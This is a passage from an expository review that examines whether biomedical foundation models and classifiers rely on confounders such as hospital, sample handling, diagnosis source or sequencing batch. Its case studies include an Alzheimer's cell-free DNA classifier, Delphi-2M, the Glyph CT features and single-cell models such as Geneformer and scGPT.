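Data from a hospital held out of the classifier's training may still have been used to train the foundation model. Nine of the 20 pathology models that Grisi and colleagues tested had TCGA slides in their training data. One of them, Midnight-12k, was trained only on TCGA. It ranked seventh by median margin on Camelyon but first on PathoROB's TCGA dataset. Overlap may have helped it there, although it also ranked first on the oesophagus slides, and other models trained on TCGA showed no comparable advantage. Several developers use private archives and do not disclose every source, so outsiders often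 cannot tell whether a model was trained on a particular hospital's data.

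## Tracing which internal features drive a prediction

The tests for hospital shortcuts in pathology worked because researchers already suspected that the hospital mattered. But a classifier may rely on something that nobody has thought to record. To find it, researchers can work back from the prediction to the parts of the embedding that produced it, usually with a sparse autoencoder and an attribution method.

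Goodfire and Prima Mente applied this approach to a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood. It led them to the length of DNA fragments, which may reflect the disease or how clinics and laboratories handled the blood.

### Splitting an embedding into features

A single number in an embedding usually responds to several unrelated things, so looking at the numbers one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the embedding z as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder first gives every entry a score:

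a = Ez + c

where training sets the matrix E and the constants c. Top-k selection then keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(a, k)

With k = 2, for example, the scores (4.1, 0.3, 2.2, −0.5, 1.9) become (4.1, 0, 2.2, 0, 0). Finally, a decoder rebuilds the embedding from the scores that remain:

ẑ = m + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here m is a constant, fⱼ is the activation of feature j, and dⱼ is that feature's direction, meaning the change it makes to the embedding per unit of activation. Training adjusts E, c, m and all the directions to minimise the reconstruction loss

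L = ‖z − ẑ‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones.

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, trained an SAE of this kind on CT scans of the abdomen. Each scan's embedding has 2,048 numbers, and the dictionary has 8,192 entries, of which only 40 can be active for any one scan. Because of this limit, the SAE reduces its loss most by learning directions for patterns that many scans share. It is trained without diagnoses, so a laboratory artefact that recurs in the data can get its own feature just as a disease can. Such a feature can help researchers find a shortcut if they recognise the artefact.

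The SAE never rebuilds the embedding exactly, so a classifier may use information that the SAE has lost. Two SAEs trained on the same embeddings can also produce different features.

### Estimating what each feature contributes

Let g(z) be the classifier's output, such as the log-odds of disease. Switching off feature j removes fⱼdⱼ from the embedding. The gradient ∇g records how fast the output rises as each number in z increases, so for a small change

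g(z) − g(z − fⱼdⱼ) ≈ fⱼ × (∇g(z)·dⱼ)

The right-hand side is the feature's attribution, which is its activation multiplied by the sensitivity of the output along the feature's direction. For logistic regression, the log-odds are w·z + b, so the gradient is w everywhere and the formula is exact.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the classifier's weights are w = (1.5, −2) with b = 0, and three features are active for one patient:

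| Feature | Activation | Direction | Sensitivity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fragments | 2 | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| High methylation | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| One genomic region | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The attributions add up to log-odds of 2.3, or a 91% chance of disease. Without the short-fragment feature, the log-odds would be −0.7, or a 33% chance. Methylation is the most active feature, and a probe could detect it, but it contributes nothing to the prediction because its direction has a dot product of zero with w.

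The approximation can be poor when the output does not change linearly with the feature. If g is the probability instead of the log-odds, its slope at 91% is shallow. The formula then predicts that removing the short-fragment feature would lower the probability by 25 percentage points, but it actually falls by 58. Using log-odds avoids the problem here, but a deep classifier is also nonlinear internally, so researchers still need to check high attributions by ablation.

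### The Alzheimer's model

According to *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, Prima Mente's Pleiades model comes in three sizes, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of proprietary human DNA data. Each token represents one DNA letter or a methyl group attached to the DNA. In the trade publication GEN, the company reports an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and 97% when it adds blood proteins such as pTau-217. "Success rate" could mean several things, and neither figure shows what the model relies on.

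Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* addresses that question. Prima Mente had trained the Alzheimer's classifier on 81 people from an Oxford University study, about half of whom were clinically diagnosed with the disease. Patients and controls were well matched for age and sex. The classifier used only cell-free DNA fragments from regions where methylation differs between the relevant cell types. Pleiades turns each fragment into an embedding, and the classifier combines these by region, then into one embedding for the patient.

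Goodfire began with probes on the embeddings of single fragments. The probes recovered methylation and fragment length accurately, but recovered less information about where in the genome a fragment came from. Both methylation and length were therefore available to the classifier.

To find out which it used, Goodfire trained a BatchTopK SAE on the last layer of Pleiades. This variant limits the number of active features across a whole batch of fragments, so some fragments can have more active features than others. Goodfire then used gradient attribution to find nine features that it says account for most of the classifier's performance. All nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation and not to fragment length.

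Fragment length does have a biological meaning. In a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, with about 147 base pairs around each core and about 167 including the linking DNA. When a cell dies, enzymes tend to cut between the spools, so fragments of about 167 base pairs are the most common in blood.

Goodfire found that the embeddings lie along a U-shaped curve in order of fragment length, with distinctive curvature near 147 and 167 base pairs. Its post calls the curvature at 167 a minimum in one place and a peak in another. Goodfire suggests that these lengths may be especially informative for tasks such as diagnosis. But 167 is also the most common length in healthy people, so training on cell-free DNA could give it a distinctive representation even if it doesn't help detect Alzheimer's.

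A correlation with length also does not show what a feature responds to. Longer fragments have room for more methyl groups, for instance, so a feature that counts methyl groups would correlate with length too. Comparing the feature's activation on fragments of equal length but different methylation would help distinguish a response to length from a response to methylation.

### A simple classifier built from fragment length

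Goodfire next checked whether fragment length could predict Alzheimer's without Pleiades. The company calculated seven measures in each of 354 regions, such as the median length and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, giving 2,478 candidates. It then drew 100 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the same people with some repeated and others left out. It fit a logistic regression using the 11 measures it had selected in at least 90 of these samples.

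Goodfire tested this classifier on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA (the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing). Goodfire also used the same selection procedure to build classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
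| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

On a separate Parkinson's dataset, Goodfire's final classifier scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62), no better than guessing.

The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, which is some evidence that the classifier works in the second cohort. The evidence that length works better than methylation is weaker. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so the comparison requires an interval for the difference itself. If the errors were independent, the widths of the two intervals would imply an interval of about −0.09 to 0.55 for the difference of 0.23. The true interval is probably narrower because both classifiers were tested on the same 25 people, but it could still include zero. Adding methylation and cell type raises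 the score from 0.78 to 0.84, a gain much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Halving the width of these intervals would take about four times as many people, or roughly 100.

Selection in 90 of 100 bootstrap samples is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because all the samples come from the same 81 people. Even if none of the 2,478 candidate measures were related to Alzheimer's, we would expect two or three to differ between patients and controls by chance at a significance level of 0.001, and these would tend to reappear in the resamples. The second cohort provides a better test, but it includes only 25 people.

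Goodfire takes the Parkinson's result as a sign that the classifier may be specific to Alzheimer's. The result is evidence against the classifier detecting neurodegeneration in general. But a classifier that had learned a difference in how the Oxford study handled blood from patients and controls would also score about 0.5 on a Parkinson's dataset where both groups' samples were handled the same way.

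Success in OPTIMA is evidence against an artefact found only in the first study. Goodfire says the two cohorts differ in age, diagnostic method and any effects of sample collection or sequencing. But a second cohort can have the same flaw as the first, as happened with the autism classifier. If both studies tended to collect patients' blood in one place and controls' blood in another, with different delays before processing, a classifier that detected the delay could still succeed in OPTIMA. Goodfire acknowledges that the link with fragment length could come from a confounder rather than the disease.

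Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. Its customer story, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, promotes the interpretability platform it supplied to Prima Mente and invites other companies to get in touch. The story presents the discovery of new biomarkers as an outcome, while the research post calls the work an early proof of concept. The story also mentions that Goodfire switched off the main signals to look for subtler ones, but reports no result. The change in AUROC after this ablation would be better evidence than the attributions that the classifier relies on fragment length.

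### How handling can change fragment length

Before a laboratory can sequence cell-free DNA, staff must spin the blood to separate the plasma from the cells. If they wait too long, white blood cells break open and release long strands of DNA into the plasma. The review *Emerging frontiers of cell-free DNA fragmentomics* cites evidence that this contamination appears when blood stands for more than six hours in an EDTA tube, which contains a common anticoagulant. Other tubes stabilise the cells for longer.

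Van der Pol, Moldovan and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of tubes in *The effect of pre-analytical and physiological variables on cell-free DNA fragmentation*. They collected blood from each of ten healthy people and six people with lung cancer in both an EDTA tube and a stabilising tube. The share of short fragments (100 to 150 base pairs) did not differ significantly between the tubes. In 30 other samples with recorded processing times, this share also did not differ significantly between samples processed in less than four hours and those that took longer.

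These results are reassuring, but the groups were very small. In the lung cancer group, the p-value for the difference between tubes was 0.062. With six pairs, the two lowest p-values that the usual exact version of this test can produce are about 0.031 and 0.062. A result of 0.062 therefore means that five of the six patients must have shifted in the same direction, and the sixth must have had the smallest shift. A larger study might well find a real effect. The four-hour comparison is also weak evidence about samples that travel overnight.

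More worrying for the Alzheimer's classifier, healthy samples clustered by the clinical centre that had collected them, whichever tube the centre used. The clusters appeared in two maps, one based on the ratio of short to long fragments in each part of the genome and the other on the sequences at the ends of fragments. Van der Pol and colleagues had processed the samples from both centres by the same procedure. The centres may have recruited different kinds of people or handled the blood differently before it arrived, but either way, healthy people's fragments carried enough information to identify the centre.

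Larger differences appear between fresh and stored samples. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* compared 219 clinical samples and found shorter DNA fragments in immediately separated plasma than in archived plasma, probably because blood cells had contaminated the archived samples. Fragment size also varied significantly among seven DNA extraction kits. But in 23 healthy volunteers, EDTA tubes processed within an hour gave much the same fragment sizes as stabilising tubes processed after 24 or 72 hours, so careful handling can remove much of the problem.

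Computation after sequencing cannot reliably remove batch effects. *A standardized framework for robust fragmentomic feature extraction* processed healthy samples from several published studies with the same pipeline, and the samples still differed by study and by the kits used to extract the DNA and prepare it for sequencing.

Contamination could produce the pattern Goodfire reports. Measures of very short fragments were over-represented among the 11 measures it selected, and Goodfire suggests that truncated fragments are a sign of Alzheimer's. Suppose 20% of the fragments in a fresh sample are short. If broken blood cells add one long fragment for every four fragments already there, the short share falls to 16%. If a study separated patients' plasma promptly but controls' plasma late, the patients would appear to have a larger share of short fragments even with no biological difference.

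Goodfire took a precaution against batch effects by replacing each measure with its rank among the regions within the same person. Ranking removes any change that affects all regions equally, but contamination need not do that. Suppose that two regions start with these fragments, and that blood cells then add 50 long ones to each:

| | Short fragments before | Short fragments after |
|---|---|---|
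| Region X | 24 of 100 (24%) | 24 of 150 (16%) |
| Region Y | 44 of 200 (22%) | 44 of 250 (17.6%) |

The two regions swap order even though the contamination was the same in both, because contamination dilutes regions with fewer initial fragments more. The ranking step therefore makes a handling artefact less likely but does not rule it out.

Van der Pol and colleagues found a higher share of short fragments in men than in women, which is one reason to match both the training and test cohorts for sex. They found no significant effect of age, but the median age in that group was 34 and the oldest person was 64, so we can infer little from this result about people in their seventies and eighties.

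### Separating disease from handling

One experiment would handle blood samples from the same person in different ways. Researchers would take several tubes of blood from every patient and control, then process one tube immediately and the others after fixed delays. They could vary the tube type and extraction kit in the same way. Staff who didn't know the diagnoses would run the samples in random order, and the classifier would score every tube with its weights unchanged.

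If delay alone changed a person's score by about as much as the average gap between patients and controls, handling could explain the original result. If patients still scored higher than controls when all tubes were handled identically, handling could not be the whole explanation. The experiment would show how sensitive the classifier is to each step, but researchers would still need the original samples' records to determine whether handling had differed between the groups.

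A study that collects blood before anyone knows the diagnosis would be more convincing still. Researchers would recruit people who arrive at memory clinics with symptoms, process all the blood by one protocol, and compare scores only after brain scans or spinal fluid tests had established who had Alzheimer's. Staff who don't know the diagnoses can't handle samples from patients and controls differently. According to GEN, Pleiades is already in a clinical study of people with suspected neurodegenerative conditions at 15 sites in the UK. That study could be such a test if all the sites follow the same protocol and record their processing times.

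Neither design would explain why Alzheimer's shortens the fragments, if it does. Researchers would also have to find out which cells release the additional short fragments, perhaps from the fragments' methylation, and whether the number of these fragments increases as the disease progresses.

### Delphi-2M and the source of a diagnosis

In health records, the equivalent of handling is the route by which a diagnosis reached the database. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, found clear traces of this route in Delphi-2M, a disease-prediction model. They adapted the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, and trained it on the histories of 402,799 people in UK Biobank. The model takes a person's diagnoses and the age at each, plus sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking, and predicts the rates of more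 than 1,000 diseases and of death.

UK Biobank combines diagnoses from hospitals, family doctors, disease registries and the participants themselves, but not every source is available for every person. Someone without linked hospital data appears never to have had the diseases that only hospitals record. Delphi-2M learned this pattern, and for diseases found only in hospital records, it predicts rates ten times higher on average in people who already have another hospital diagnosis. About 93% of septicaemia diagnoses come from hospitals, and the model predicts a rate eight times higher for people with any other hospital record.

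Some of that increase is surely real, since people who have been in hospital are generally sicker. To see how individual diagnoses influence a prediction, Shmatko and colleagues used SHAP, an attribution method that hides parts of the input and measures how the output changes. SHAP averages a record's effect over different combinations of the other records. Suppose that diagnosis A alone raises the log of a predicted rate by 2, diagnosis B alone raises it by 1, and the two together raise it by 2. Then

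A's contribution = [2 + (2 − 1)] / 2 = 1.5

B's contribution = [1 + (2 − 2)] / 2 = 0.5

Hiding only B would have changed nothing, because A already supplied the same information. Averaging reveals that B also carries some of it.

With this method, diagnoses that came mainly from one source had more influence on predictions of other diagnoses from the same source. The model's internal representations of diseases also grouped partly by source. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of these associations are artefacts of incomplete records, while others may reflect how doctors diagnose related diseases in the same setting. A simple further test would be to add a trivial hospital diagnosis, such as an ingrown toenail, to a healthy person's history. If the predicted rate of septicaemia rose sharply, the model would be responding to the presence of hospital data.

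The effect on overall accuracy seems to have been limited. The unchanged model had an average AUROC of 0.67 on 1.93 million people in Denmark, where the diagnoses come from national hospital and death registers, against 0.69 in a comparable test in UK Biobank. But if nearly everyone's diagnoses come from hospitals, a shortcut based on hospital records would raise most people's predicted rates together and leave the AUROC almost unchanged. Comparing predicted and actual rates in Denmark would be a better test for this shortcut.

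Shmatko and colleagues did remove a different artefact before training. UK Biobank recorded smoking, drinking and body mass when people joined, and nobody in the data could have died before joining. A model could therefore have learned that the risk of death rises suddenly after these entries. To prevent this, the team moved the entries to random times, up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later, and accepted that this probably also weakened the true effects of smoking, drinking and body mass.

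Delphi-2M also reproduces the differences in disease rates between ethnic groups in UK Biobank, although ethnicity was not one of its inputs. This does not show that it infers ethnicity, because a model that projects each person's history forwards will predict more illness for a group that has more recorded illness.

### Glyph and features from CT scans

Glyph is a more systematic attempt to find disease markers inside foundation models. Holland and colleagues applied it to CT scans, the radiologists' written reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. They trained one SAE for each type of data at Stanford's main hospital and obtained 4,285 features. They tested every feature against 141 diseases that patients developed between one and four years after the scan.

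Of the 604,185 possible pairs, 4,463 showed a positive association that remained significant after a strict correction for multiple testing, and these pairs involved 397 features. Without changing the SAEs, the researchers looked for the same associations in other patients. About 69% reappeared in a held-out group at the same hospital and 74% at a community hospital. At the Mayo Clinic, where they tested only features from scans and reports, 55% reappeared.

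Having separate features lets researchers adjust for one while testing another. For example, one feature detects ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. It was associated with 10 liver diseases, but only one of these associations survived adjustment for other features, including one for cirrhosis, which causes ascites. About 27% of all 4,463 associations survived adjustment for up to ten other features and for age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol and smoking. The larger number of patients makes this check for confounding possible, and it is much more direct than the one Goodfire made in the Alzheimer's study.

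However, none of the six standard covariates records the scanner, the ward or the scanning protocol. Holland and colleagues reduced some technical differences by converting all scans to a common resolution and measuring each feature relative to its average at the same site. When they compared Glyph with published markers, they also set aside features that mainly reflected the intensity of care, such as the presence of a pacemaker. But their main analyses test whether an association recurs at other sites, not whether the feature itself tracks a scanner or a department.

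Adjusting for each hospital's average does not remove an artefact that varies within the hospital. Suppose a hospital scans emergency patients on one scanner and outpatients on another. If 20% of the emergency patients and 10% of the outpatients later develop kidney disease, a feature that detects only the emergency scanner will have an odds ratio of 2.25 for kidney disease. It will probably be associated with many other diseases too, because emergency patients are sicker. If other hospitals divide their patients between similar scanners in the same way, the association will reappear there.

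This possibility matters most for an image feature that Holland and colleagues call I87. It was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases, more than any other feature, and these spanned all 11 disease groups. I87 correlates with previous gallbladder removal and, more weakly, with several signs of liver disease, but these did not explain its disease associations, and 52 of the 96 remained after adjustment. The researchers suggest that the CT model may have learned a previously unrecognised sign of disease. Because I87 is associated with so many unrelated conditions, it could also reflect how or where hospitals scan their sickest patients.

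Radiologists' reports can't be used to determine whether each high-risk image feature reflects disease or a scanner artefact, because nearly half of these features were not consistently documented in them. Some of the undocumented features are genuine findings. For example, scans that strongly activated one feature that predicts septicaemia showed severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. But radiologists would not normally describe a scanner artefact either, so a feature's absence from reports is compatible with both explanations. The next step for I87 would be to test whether it predicts the scanner or department within one hospital, and then whether it still predicts disease among outpatients who were all scanned on the same machine.

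## Checking explanations of single-cell models against baselines and experiments

CT scans only let researchers observe which features accompany disease, but with cells in a dish they can also turn down one gene and measure how the others respond. This gives them an independent check on what a model appears to have learned. The check has given mixed results for Geneformer and scGPT, two widely used foundation models of single cells. Both contain a good deal of recognisable biology, but some explanations of how they work do worse than simple statistics about each gene.

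### Filling in a hidden gene

Both models take the gene expression of one cell as input. According to the review *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models*, Geneformer receives a list of genes ranked by their expression in that cell, adjusted for each gene's abundance across the training data. The ranking discards absolute amounts, so a batch effect that doubled every reading would leave the input unchanged, but one that affected some genes more than others would change it. scGPT receives each gene's identity and its binned expression level.

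Developers train Geneformer and scGPT by masking, which means hiding some of a cell's genes and having the model predict either the missing gene (Geneformer) or its expression level (scGPT) from the rest. Genes that share a function or a control mechanism tend to be active in the same cells, so developers hope the model will learn to identify the type of cell and use it to predict what is hidden.

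The model can fill in hidden genes more easily by using other genes that rise and fall with them. Suppose genes come in groups of five that vary together, and training hides 15% of genes at random. The chance that all four partners of a hidden gene are also hidden is 0.15⁴, or about 1 in 2,000. The model can therefore nearly always infer the hidden gene's value from a visible partner, whether the cell comes from the liver or the immune system.

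Copying a gene's expression level from its partner genes fails in cell types where their levels don't rise and fall together. If such a type makes up 1% of the training cells, learning the exception can improve the model's average accuracy on that gene by at most one percentage point, so training does little to make the model learn it.

Hacohen, Bingham and colleagues argue in *Taking The Easy Way Out* that single-cell models do take this shortcut and that it does the most harm for rare and transitional cell types. Their alternative, CorrMask, links genes whose expression varies together and hides each linked group as a whole. In the example above, CorrMask would hide a gene's four partners along with it. The researchers trained models on data from particular tissues and report that CorrMask substantially improved the labelling of under-represented cell types, improved predictions of which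 genes are sensitive to dosage, and matched standard training with as little as a third of the data.

We would expect these gains if random masking encourages copying. But hiding whole groups also makes the task harder in general, which might help by itself. A comparison with masking that hides equally large groups of unrelated genes would separate the two explanations. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, another account of the same work, says only that a model "may" rebuild hidden genes from their partners.

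Single-cell models used without further training have performed poorly against simple standard methods. Microsoft's alternative explanation is that they may never have learned to predict hidden genes well. One could test both explanations by measuring how accurately a model predicts a hidden gene, then hiding the gene's closest partners too and measuring again. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model was copying from those partners, while poor accuracy from the start would support Microsoft's explanation.

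Copying matters for batch effects because genes can also vary together for technical reasons. Suppose two unrelated genes each have a variance of 1 within a batch, and a second batch of the same size raises both readings by 2. Across all the cells, their covariance is

¼ × 2 × 2 = 1

which is the formula that tied harmless alleles to harmful ones in the first section. Each gene's variance rises to 2, so the correlation between them is 0.5. A model that recognises the batch will fill in either gene more accurately. Masked training therefore rewards a model for representing batches, even though nobody has given it a batch label or a diagnosis.

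### Attention against simple baselines

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, neural networks in which each layer has several attention heads. An attention weight measures how much the representation of one gene draws on another gene in the same cell. Researchers have used these weights to infer gene regulatory networks, treating a large weight as a sign that one gene regulates the other.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined this reading in 37 analyses with 153 statistical tests. The main check used an existing experiment on more than 640,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line. The experimenters had used CRISPR interference, which reduces a chosen gene's expression without cutting the DNA, on 2,024 genes. For each of these genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention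 score with it. The AUROC is the chance that a gene whose expression changed ranks above one whose expression did not.

He compared attention with the plain correlation between two genes' expression and with three single-gene measures: average expression, variance from cell to cell, and dropout rate (the share of cells in which the experiment detects none of the gene's RNA). The table gives results for Geneformer in K562 and in RPE1, a retinal cell line.

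| Information used | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three single-gene measures | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to these | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Ranking genes by variance gives the same order whichever gene the experimenters turn down, so the ranking cannot contain information about which genes regulate which. It still scores well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. If the same 100 genes changed after every intervention, a fixed list of those 100 would score a perfect 1 each time. Genes with high expression are also easier to measure, so a real change in them is more likely to reach statistical significance. The variance ranking resembles the classifier in the first section's worked example, which scored 0.80 using only each person's population.

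In the RPE1 column, attention clearly beat correlation but added almost nothing to the single-gene measures. Without that single-gene baseline, someone could have concluded that Geneformer had learned regulation that correlation misses. When Kendiukhov compared each changed gene only with unchanged genes of similar average, variance and dropout, attention's score in RPE1 fell to 0.568. In K562 cells where experimenters had switched genes on instead of turning them down, however, attention scored lower than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

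Attention has biological structure. In Geneformer's first layers, it agrees best with STRING, a database of protein interactions, and in later layers with TRRUST, a database of transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) and the genes they control. Agreement with TRRUST reached an AUROC of 0.75 at layer 15. How much of this agreement reflects expression levels depends on how an analysis adjusts for them. One adjustment removed 76% of the above-chance agreement with TRRUST, while another retained 97%.

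Kendiukhov also switched off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads and recalculated the score. Without the 50 heads that best matched TRRUST, the score was 0.701, not significantly below the original 0.704. Without 20 random heads, it fell to 0.697, which he takes as evidence that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. This evidence is weak, because removing 50 random heads did not change the score and no removal changed it by as much as 0.01.

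The way the score was calculated may also explain part of the result. The starting score of 0.704 comes from layer 13, and a layer's attention depends only on the layers before it. If Kendiukhov also used layer 13 for the scores after switching off heads, changes to layers 14 to 17 could not have affected them. That would explain why switching off every head in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704. The heads that best match TRRUST may well be concentrated in the later layers, where removing them would not change this score even if the model relied on them.

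The comparison with baselines does not depend on these ablations, and it is strong evidence against treating attention scores in general as a map of gene regulation. It is much weaker evidence that Geneformer has learned nothing about regulation, because that knowledge could be stored elsewhere in the network. Attention did show an above-chance signal for 7 of 18 transcription factors. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that he had no positive control, a realistic case in which his tests could be shown to recover known regulation.

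### Features that match a pathway

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every layer, which gave 82,525 active features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. For each feature, he checked whether the 20 genes that activated it most strongly overlapped more than expected by chance with a known pathway or other entry in five databases. 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's had at least one match.

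Kendiukhov then returned to the K562 experiment, for Geneformer only, and examined 100 of the genes whose expression the experimenters had reduced, with 20 cells for each. For 92 of them, at least one feature's activity changed significantly. Of the 100 genes, 48 were transcription factors in TRRUST, so he could check whether the features that responded were those associated with the factor's known targets. They were for only 3 of the 48, or 6.2%. He concludes that Geneformer represents which genes belong together but very little about which gene controls which.

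The 52.4% and 6.2% figures count different things, and the second test is far harder to pass. A transcription factor may not control its listed targets in K562, because TRRUST gathers its entries from many kinds of cell. Even if it does, 20 cells may be too few to show the change. Running the same test on the measured expression of those cells, without any model, would show how many of the 48 transcription factors could have passed.

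Kendiukhov himself checked a different possibility, that an autoencoder trained only on K562 cells might lack the right features. He trained another on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells, and the count rose to 5 of 48. None of the original three factors was among the five, so chance could easily account for the difference. He attributes the low rate to Geneformer itself. The control makes the autoencoder's training data a less likely cause, but it does not address the two objections about the experiment.

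The pathway matches also need a baseline. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* applied a sparse autoencoder to another model, AIDO.Cell, and found significant matches in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions, for about 64% of the features. But about 34% of the model's raw activations, the numbers that go into the autoencoder, had matches too. A match rate of 31% or 52% therefore means little without the same test on the same model's raw activations.

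Matches are common partly because a small overlap can be statistically significant. Suppose a pathway contains 100 of 20,000 genes. If 20 genes are drawn at random, the chance that four or more belong to the pathway is about three in a million. An overlap of four is therefore significant even after correcting for tests of 10,000 pathways, so a feature could be named after the pathway although 16 of its top 20 genes are not in it.

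A perfect match between a feature and a known pathway would not rule out a shortcut either. Suppose a laboratory separates controls' tissue into cells immediately, but patients' tissue only after it has stood in the hospital for several hours. The delay may cause the patients' cells to switch on their stress-response genes. A feature that detects this would correctly and exactly match the stress-response pathway, because the cells really are stressed, but a classifier that used the feature to recognise patients would still be measuring the delay.

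Kendiukhov also checked whether Geneformer uses its features when it predicts genes. He switched off 50 of them, one at a time, and found that the typical feature affected predictions for genes in its matched pathway 2.36 times as much as those for other genes. Some of this difference is built into the test, because he had matched each feature to a pathway through the genes that activate it most, and removing a feature should have the largest effect where it is most active. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, or no difference, but he gave every gene the same artificial expression level in that test, which may have hidden a real effect.

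### Features that follow a study or a donor

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* trained sparse autoencoders on scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation, and found both biological and technical features in the models as released, before any training on a specific task. According to the review *Harnessing single-cell omics for farmed animal improvement and human health*, scFoundation's training takes account of read depth (roughly how much RNA the sequencer reads from each cell) to allow for technical variation. But batches also differ in other ways.

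An earlier version of the study, which covered scGPT and scFoundation, found that many features carried information about cell types across several studies, but often without combining it into one general representation. For example, if one feature responded mainly to T cells from one study and another mainly to T cells from a second study, both would match T-cell pathways, but which of them was active would also reveal which study the cell came from. Sorting features into "biological" and "technical" by their pathway matches would miss this.

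Researchers can find out what such a feature tracks by comparing its activity in cells of the same type from different donors and batches. They can separate batch from donor, and so from the donor's ancestry, only if the laboratory processed some donors' cells in more than one batch.

The study also reports that editing features reduced unwanted technical effects while preserving the main biological signal. The features therefore influence the model's output, but a disease classifier built on the model might not use them.

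Kendiukhov trained classifiers to identify donors using features calculated from pairs of genes in Tabula Sapiens, a large atlas of human cells. They reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.87 for immune cells from 21 donors and 0.94 to 0.96 for lung cells from four. Classifiers that identified which of two sequencing methods had produced the data reached 0.96 to 0.99. These results describe the data and not the inside of a model, but a model trained on such data has ample opportunity to learn differences between both donors and sequencing methods.

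To see which gene pairs were most affected, he recalculated each pair's correlation with the donors equally represented and computed

index = |r_full − r_balanced| / |r_full|

with 0.01 as the smallest allowed denominator. A correlation that drops from 0.30 to 0.12 has an index of 0.6, above his threshold of 0.5. In the lung data, 10.1% of pairs exceeded the threshold, compared with 54.6% in the immune data, where the donors had contributed much less evenly. The second figure probably overstates the damage, because a trivial change from 0.020 to 0.008 also gives 0.6. But 17.1% of the immune pairs changed sign, so genes that had seemed to rise together now seemed to move in opposite directions, or the reverse.

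He recommends always holding out whole donors for testing. This matters more for single cells than for most medical data, because a dataset can contain 100,000 cells from only four people. After a random split of the cells, a classifier that recognises the four donors can label every test cell correctly.

### What an experiment on cells can settle about patients

Experiments that turn down a gene avoid the confounding found in patient data. The experimenter chooses which gene to change and compares the altered cells with controls that are otherwise alike, so if the expression of other genes then changes, the intervention is very probably the cause. This makes the experiments a good test of claims about gene regulation in the cells used.

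What experiments in K562 cells can show about ancestry is limited, because all K562 cells descend from one person with leukaemia and so have the same ancestry, treated or not. A model could use ancestry in every prediction about patients and still perform well on K562 cells. Repeating the experiments in cells from many donors would show whether a gene's effect differs with ancestry. That would help to decide whether a model's use of ancestry is spurious, but it would not show whether the model uses ancestry at all.

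Experiments on cells can also confirm a finding without revealing the mistake behind it. In the delayed-tissue example, suppose researchers use the model to find which gene to turn down to make patients' cells look more like those of controls. It might identify a gene that drives the stress response. Turning that gene down in the laboratory would reduce the stress response as predicted, and the gene would seem to be a promising drug target, even though the stress came from the delay, not the disease.

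The choice of outcome can guard against this. In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Geneformer's developer Christina Theodoris describes using the model on limited data from patients with cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, to find candidate treatment targets. Her team then tested the candidates with functional assays in cells. An assay that measures how strongly heart cells contract, for example, does not depend on how the model represents a diseased cell. If all the cells were handled alike, a gene that only reversed the effects of slow handling would be unlikely to pass. Success in such an assay supports the target, but the classifier used to find it could still have relied partly on handling.

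## Editing the input or the network to test for a shortcut

To find out whether a patient classifier relied on ancestry or on slow sample handling, researchers have to edit the classifier's input or the classifier itself, because experiments on cells can't show which one it used.

Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray x log-odds of disease g(x), and we suspect that it uses a stamp the hospital puts in the corner. We make a copy x′ that lacks the stamp and is otherwise identical. The difference

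effect of the stamp = g(x) − g(x′)

includes every route by which the stamp could reach the diagnosis, so we don't need to know where in the network it is processed. If the difference is zero on many X-rays, the diagnosis does not depend on the stamp, though it may still depend on other marks of the same hospital.

An ablation removes part of the network but leaves the X-ray unchanged, so the resulting change in g measures everything that part contributed, legitimate or not. The diagnosis may change because the part carried information about the lungs, or stay the same because another part carries the same information about the stamp. Researchers therefore learn little about a shortcut from an ablation unless they also edit the input.

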